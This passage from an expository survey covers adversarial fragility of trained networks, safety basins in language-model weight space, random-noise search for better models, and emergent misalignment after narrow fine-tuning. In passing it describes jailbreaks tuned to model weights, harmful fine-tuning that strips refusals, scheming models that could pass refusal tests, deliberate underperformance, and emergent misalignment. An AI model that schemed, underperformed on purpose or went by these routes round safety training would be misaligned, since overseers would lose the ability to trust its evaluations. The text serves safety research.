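Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, describe how later work dropped the condition on layer widths, and prove a version for convolutional networks, which are often used for images. A single gradient step on the input, of length about ‖x‖/√d for a typical input, flips the answer with probability at least 0.95. The proof requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU.

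These theorems are about volume under a Gaussian distribution and support the weak form of the rarity premise. In the linear example, only about one draw in 10¹² gives a classifier that withstands every change of length 7, a quarter of the image's length. But robustness with some margin is an open condition, so the robust weights have positive volume.

Training can reach these rare weights. Suppose gradient descent fits the linear classifier to this one image, with squared error and a target output of 1. Each step adds a multiple of x to w, so the part of the starting weights perpendicular to x never changes. If w starts at zero, it converges to x/784, and the nearest input with the opposite answer is 28 away, the greatest distance possible. If w starts at standard random values, where ‖w‖ is about 1, the final distance is about 1, so the trained classifier is as fragile as a random one.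 Starting weights a tenth as large give a distance of about 9.

Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even. For most images, again scaled to length 28, they found a change of a few units that flipped the network's answer. Their theorem cannot explain this result because it is about random weights.

### A proof about trained networks

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study two-layer ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes, labelled 1 and −1, where the inputs have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. They prove that some network classifies every training input correctly and withstands any change shorter than a fixed fraction of √d, but that training converges to networks that much smaller changes can fool.

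The proof relies on a bias of the optimizer. The exponential loss of an example is e^(−q), where q is the network's output multiplied by the correct label. This loss falls as q rises but never reaches zero, so once the network classifies every example correctly, its weights grow without limit. Multiplying all the weights of such a network by the same positive number does not change its answers, so the answers depend only on the direction of the weights.

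An earlier theorem shows that this direction satisfies the first-order conditions, called the KKT conditions, for minimizing the sum of the squared weights while keeping every q at least 1. The KKT conditions are the counterpart of a zero gradient for problems with constraints. Equivalently, training favours a large margin, meaning a large value of the smallest q for weights of a given total size.

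A large margin in this sense can mean poor robustness. Take 10,000 inputs of length 100, all at right angles to each other, half in each class. Here are three networks that give an output of exactly 1 or −1, as required, on every input:

| Network | Sum of squared weights | Input change that flips an answer |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per input, each with a threshold | 20,004 | At least 50 |
| One unit per input, no thresholds | 200 | About 1.4 |
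| One unit per class, no thresholds | 2.8 | About 1.0 |

The sums of squared weights are the smallest that rescaling the individual units allows. Vardi and colleagues use the first two networks as an illustration. In the first, a threshold keeps each unit off until the input is close to the one example that unit recognizes. In the second, every input is exactly at the point where thousands of other units start to switch on. A small change to the input can switch on all 5,000 units for the opposite class, and although each adds very little, together they outweigh the one correct unit. The thresholds make the first network robust, but they also make its sum of squared weights about a hundred times as large, so a bias towards small weights disfavours them.

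The theorem itself covers every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width. The proof has three parts:

1. Every training example has q exactly equal to 1.
2. Let z be a suitable multiple of the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Subtracting z from an input in class 1 does not increase the contribution of any unit that favours class 1.
3. The same change increases the total contribution of the units that favour class −1 by at least 2, which takes the output from 1 to −1 or below.

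Adding z does the same to inputs in class −1. If neither class is too small, the length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m), where m is the number of examples. Since z depends only on the data, every network that this training could converge to misclassifies every training example after the same change.

Vardi and colleagues identify a set of weights that training approaches and prove that every network in it lacks the property. The argument from rarity depends on safe weights being rare and trained weights being typical. Their proof depends on neither, so it is a better model for a pessimistic argument about safety.

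The robust networks that fit the data have positive volume, but this does not make training end at one. They have positive volume because the robust network in their construction stays robust under small changes to its weights. Within a certain distance of each training input, the correct unit's output stays at ½ or more and every other unit stays well short of switching on. By the theorem, training would leave the robust set even if it started there with the weights scaled up enough to make the loss small.

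The theorem limits the number of examples, m, to about d/3 if the inputs are exactly at right angles to each other and to roughly √d if they point in random directions. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger datasets, with up to d^1.5 examples and d up to 1,000. At least 92 per cent of the examples had nearly the smallest q, and a single change much shorter than √d flipped the answers on all of these. Networks with 100 to 8,000 units were about equally fragile. The researchers trained the networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much further than engineers normally do.

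### What the outcome depends on

Later work covers finite training runs. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, study inputs that form k clusters, with the cluster centres at right angles to one another and several clusters in each class. They prove that after a finite number of gradient steps, the weights of each unit are close to a multiple of the average of the cluster centres in its class, like the third network in the table. The trained network classifies new inputs almost perfectly, but changes of length about √(d/k) make it misclassify them. Other networks withstand changes of length about √d, which is √k times as large. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) had shown a similar weakness for clustered data in the limit of infinite training.

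Li and colleagues then change only the labels, marking each training example with its cluster and not just its class. Gradient descent now learns one cluster per unit, and the resulting network withstands changes of length about √d when used to tell the two original classes apart. The researchers also construct a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but is still fragile, so the robustness depends on the optimizer's bias as well as the labels.

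The theorem assumes that d is at least of order k¹⁰, which no ordinary image dataset satisfies even for ten clusters. But the effect of the labels also appeared in experiments. Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers on handwritten digits and on small photographs, using either two labels or ten. On the same two-class task, the networks trained with ten labels were more accurate under attack.

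A different activation function can also reverse the result. According to *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), when ordinary ReLU is replaced with a modified, polynomial version, units tend to learn individual clusters and the network becomes robust. A proof that training selects unsafe weights therefore applies to one combination of data, labels, architecture and loss.

Even when the bias favours robustness, training may take too long to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse a network with two ReLU units and two training examples, x = −1 in one class and x = 1 in the other. The most robust boundary between the classes is at 0. Once the network classifies both examples correctly with low enough loss, gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but after t steps the remaining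 distance is proportional to 1/ln t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If the boundary is 0.1 from 0 after a million steps, it will still be about 0.05 away after a trillion.

The slow rate applies to almost every choice of the four starting weights. The exceptions satisfy an exact equation in those weights, so they form a set of measure zero. Measure zero is the right notion here because the claim is about starting weights, which engineers draw at random.

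All these proofs are about which weights training selects. They cover two-layer networks and changes to the input that are small in Euclidean length. Nobody has a comparable theorem for large language models, whose possible failures include giving dangerous advice and deceiving users.

### Random changes to a language model's weights

For language models, the evidence comes from changing the weights and testing the result. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) were the first to describe safety basins, the regions around trained models in which random changes to the weights leave the model safe. They tested four open chat models with seven or eight billion weights each: two LLaMA models, one Mistral model and one Vicuna model.

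For each model, they drew a random direction in weight space and scaled it, layer by layer, to the length of the model's weights. They then moved the weights along this direction in small steps, up to half that length either way. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

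All four models kept roughly their original safety when their weights changed slightly, but lost it abruptly as the changes grew. Their scores on tests of mathematics, history and foreign policy changed more gradually, and some rose slightly before falling. LLaMA2-7B-chat still refused a harmful request after its weights were moved a quarter of their length in one direction, but complied in fluent English after they were moved equally far in the opposite direction. Moving them half their length produced nonsense in both directions. A 13-billion-weight version stayed safe over a wider range of changes.

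The counting method misclassifies some replies. Nonsense counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. A model without safety training sometimes repeated its instructions, and the phrase detector counted this as a refusal. However, Peng and colleagues found the same basin shape when they used a separate model to judge the replies, and again when they used a different set of harmful requests.

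These experiments are evidence that safety on the tested requests is an open condition around these models. They are also some evidence about volume, because random directions give a fair sample of the points at a given distance. But Peng and colleagues drew only eight directions for LLaMA2-7B-chat, and found that three were enough for a stable average. Even if a model is safe at some distance in all eight directions, up to 31 per cent of all directions could be unsafe at that distance, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

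*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. The test adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight. Under this noise, the model's average safety score on AdvBench is at least 0.9 out of 1. An average of 0.9 could mean that a tenth of the noisy models fail completely, or that all of them fail on a tenth of the requests.

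All these tests use openly harmful requests. A scheming model would also have a reason to refuse them, so its safety basin could be just as wide. The experiments measure the region in which a model keeps refusing such requests, which may contain models that would behave dangerously in other situations.

The basin also gives limited protection against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat the safety training. Peng and colleagues tried six that earlier researchers had built against LLaMA2-7B-chat, and four worked. Small random changes to the weights made these jailbreaks fail more often, presumably because their designers had tuned them to the original weights. Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker could instead tune a jailbreak to many nearby models at once.

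### Why chosen directions are different

Modest fine-tuning can move a model out of its safety basin, even though fairly large random changes to its weights do not. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the model out, while fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and safe examples kept it inside.

The two findings are compatible because weight space has so many dimensions. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to each one moves the model a total distance of about 260. But the noise moves the model only about 0.003 along any single direction fixed in advance, and the rest of the movement is at right angles to that direction.

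Suppose a flat boundary in weight space separates perfectly safe models from completely unsafe ones, and a model is on the safe side, 0.0038 from the boundary. Random noise of total length 260 carries it across only 10 per cent of the time, so the average safety score is 0.9, the same as the minimum reported for Qwen2.5-7B. But a step straight towards the boundary needs a length of only 0.0038 to reach it, about 68,000 times shorter than the random noise.

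The definition of a safety basin in *AsFT* (2025), a paper on preserving safety during fine-tuning, has the same limitation because it considers changes along only two random directions. Nearly every direction that fine-tuning might take is almost perpendicular to the plane those two span.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* uses the noise test to derive a guarantee for fine-tuned models, which weakens as fine-tuning moves the weights further. The flat boundary sets the limit for any guarantee based only on the average score. If the average is 0.9 and the noise is 0.003, the test cannot guarantee an average above 0.5 once fine-tuning has moved the weights by 0.0038. Changing each of 7.6 billion weights by one millionth moves the model 0.087, more than 20 times as far. Fine-tuned models can stay safe well beyond 0.0038, but the noise test alone cannot establish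 that they will.

The same geometry applies to robustness against changes in the input. For the linear classifier with 784 pixels, a change in a random direction typically has to be roughly 28 times as long as one in the most effective direction to have the same effect on the output. This ratio is the square root of the number of dimensions, so it is much larger for weights than for pixels.

A large basin of safe weights does not protect a model against a process that selects its direction. Even if unsafe models fill a negligible share of the ball around a safe one in weight space, gradient descent on harmful data can still move directly to them. The risk from fine-tuning depends on the distance to the nearest unsafe weights in the directions that training data can produce, which random sampling does not measure.

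### Better models near pretrained weights

Random changes can also improve a model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured the solution density, which is the probability that adding Gaussian noise to every weight raises a model's score on a task by at least a chosen amount. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, at a noise level of 0.001 per weight, the density rose steadily with model size.

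The same noise level moves a larger model further in total. The typical distance is eight times as large with 32 billion weights as with 0.5 billion. So the comparison is between neighbourhoods of different sizes, though the typical change to each weight is the same.

For large models, the density is high enough for random search to work. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, generates thousands of versions of a model by adding random noise to its weights, keeps those that score best on a small set of training problems, and combines their answers to each new problem by vote. With 50 versions voting, it did about as well as standard reinforcement learning methods given the same amount of training computation. The method achieved almost nothing when it started from untrained weights, whatever the model's size. It also failed to improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights.

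This result about volume depends on where the Gaussian is centred. A draw centred on zero has practically no chance of producing a working language model, but if the centre is a large pretrained model, the draw often does better than that model at a given task. Pretraining moves the weights from a region where good models are extremely rare to one where they are common, without changing the share of all weight space that good models fill.

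A small experiment suggests how pretraining does this. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue several kinds of curves, including straight lines, sine waves and square waves. Random changes to its weights then produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. In an untrained network, small changes made almost no difference to the shape of the continuation. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so changing its weights could hardly improve the fit.

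Part of the improvement that RandOpt produces in language models is superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it brought a Qwen model with three billion weights to 86.7 per cent accuracy. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

Gan and Isola also considered whether the models had been trained to underperform, in which case noise might have improved their performance by disrupting that behavior. They think this is unlikely, partly because the method also improved a base version of OLMo 3, whose training data and methods are public.

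None of these tests measured safety. Most of the improved models are specialists. When Gan and Isola tested 500 random weight changes on seven tasks, the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others. A change that improves mathematics could likewise weaken a model's refusals.

The noise here is a third as strong as the noise under which Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9, so most random variants of that model probably still refuse harmful requests. But RandOpt keeps only the variants with the best task scores, for example the top 50 of 5,000. If whatever raised the task scores also weakened refusals, all 50 could be unsafe even if 90 per cent of the 5,000 were safe. If task scores and refusals were unrelated, about 45 of the 50 would be safe. Nobody has tested which case is closer to the truth, and the density of variants that do well on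 the task does not show which it is.

### When narrow training has broad effects

In emergent misalignment, many weight settings fit the fine-tuning data, and training reaches a worse one than the data require. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes how a model fine-tuned on a narrow domain, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated domains. A model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise unchanged would also fit the data.

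A model with two weights, g and h, shows how this can happen. Let the amount of harm be 3g + h in the code the model writes and 3g elsewhere, so that g affects all behaviour and h affects only code. Fine-tuning starts from g = h = 0 and uses squared error to train the model towards a harm of 1 in code. The narrow solution g = 0, h = 1 fits exactly. But the gradient for g is three times as large as the gradient for h, so gradient descent converges to g = 0.3, h = 0.1. This also fits exactly, and it produces a harm of 0.9 outside code, where there were no training examples.

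Sampling by volume would give a different result. If g and h were drawn from independent standard Gaussian distributions, the harm outside code would exceed ½ in about 66 per cent of the exact fits. Fine-tuning from zero produces harm of 0.9 every time, because it always starts from the same setting and makes the smallest change that fits.

Researchers have looked for training procedures that avoid the broad effect in real models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports tests of 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one domain. None improved broad alignment without raising the training loss. So for this model, changing the schedule was not enough to lead training to a narrow solution that fit the data equally well. Such solutions may still exist, and the experiment does not measure how much volume they occupy.

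Fine-tuning on different narrow datasets also moves a model's weights in similar directions. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* compares the weight changes from several such datasets and finds relatively high cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a space of a billion dimensions, two independent random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.00003, so chance cannot explain the agreement. The models may share a direction that governs harmful behaviour in general, as g does in the two-weight example, and training on any of the datasets may move the weights along it.

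In the two-weight model, adding harmless examples that don't involve code solves the problem completely, because the narrow solution is then the only exact fit. For language models, researchers disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* studies Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights and traces much of the disagreement to the standard benchmark. Using longer prompts in the benchmark substantially changes how much misalignment it detects in the same models.
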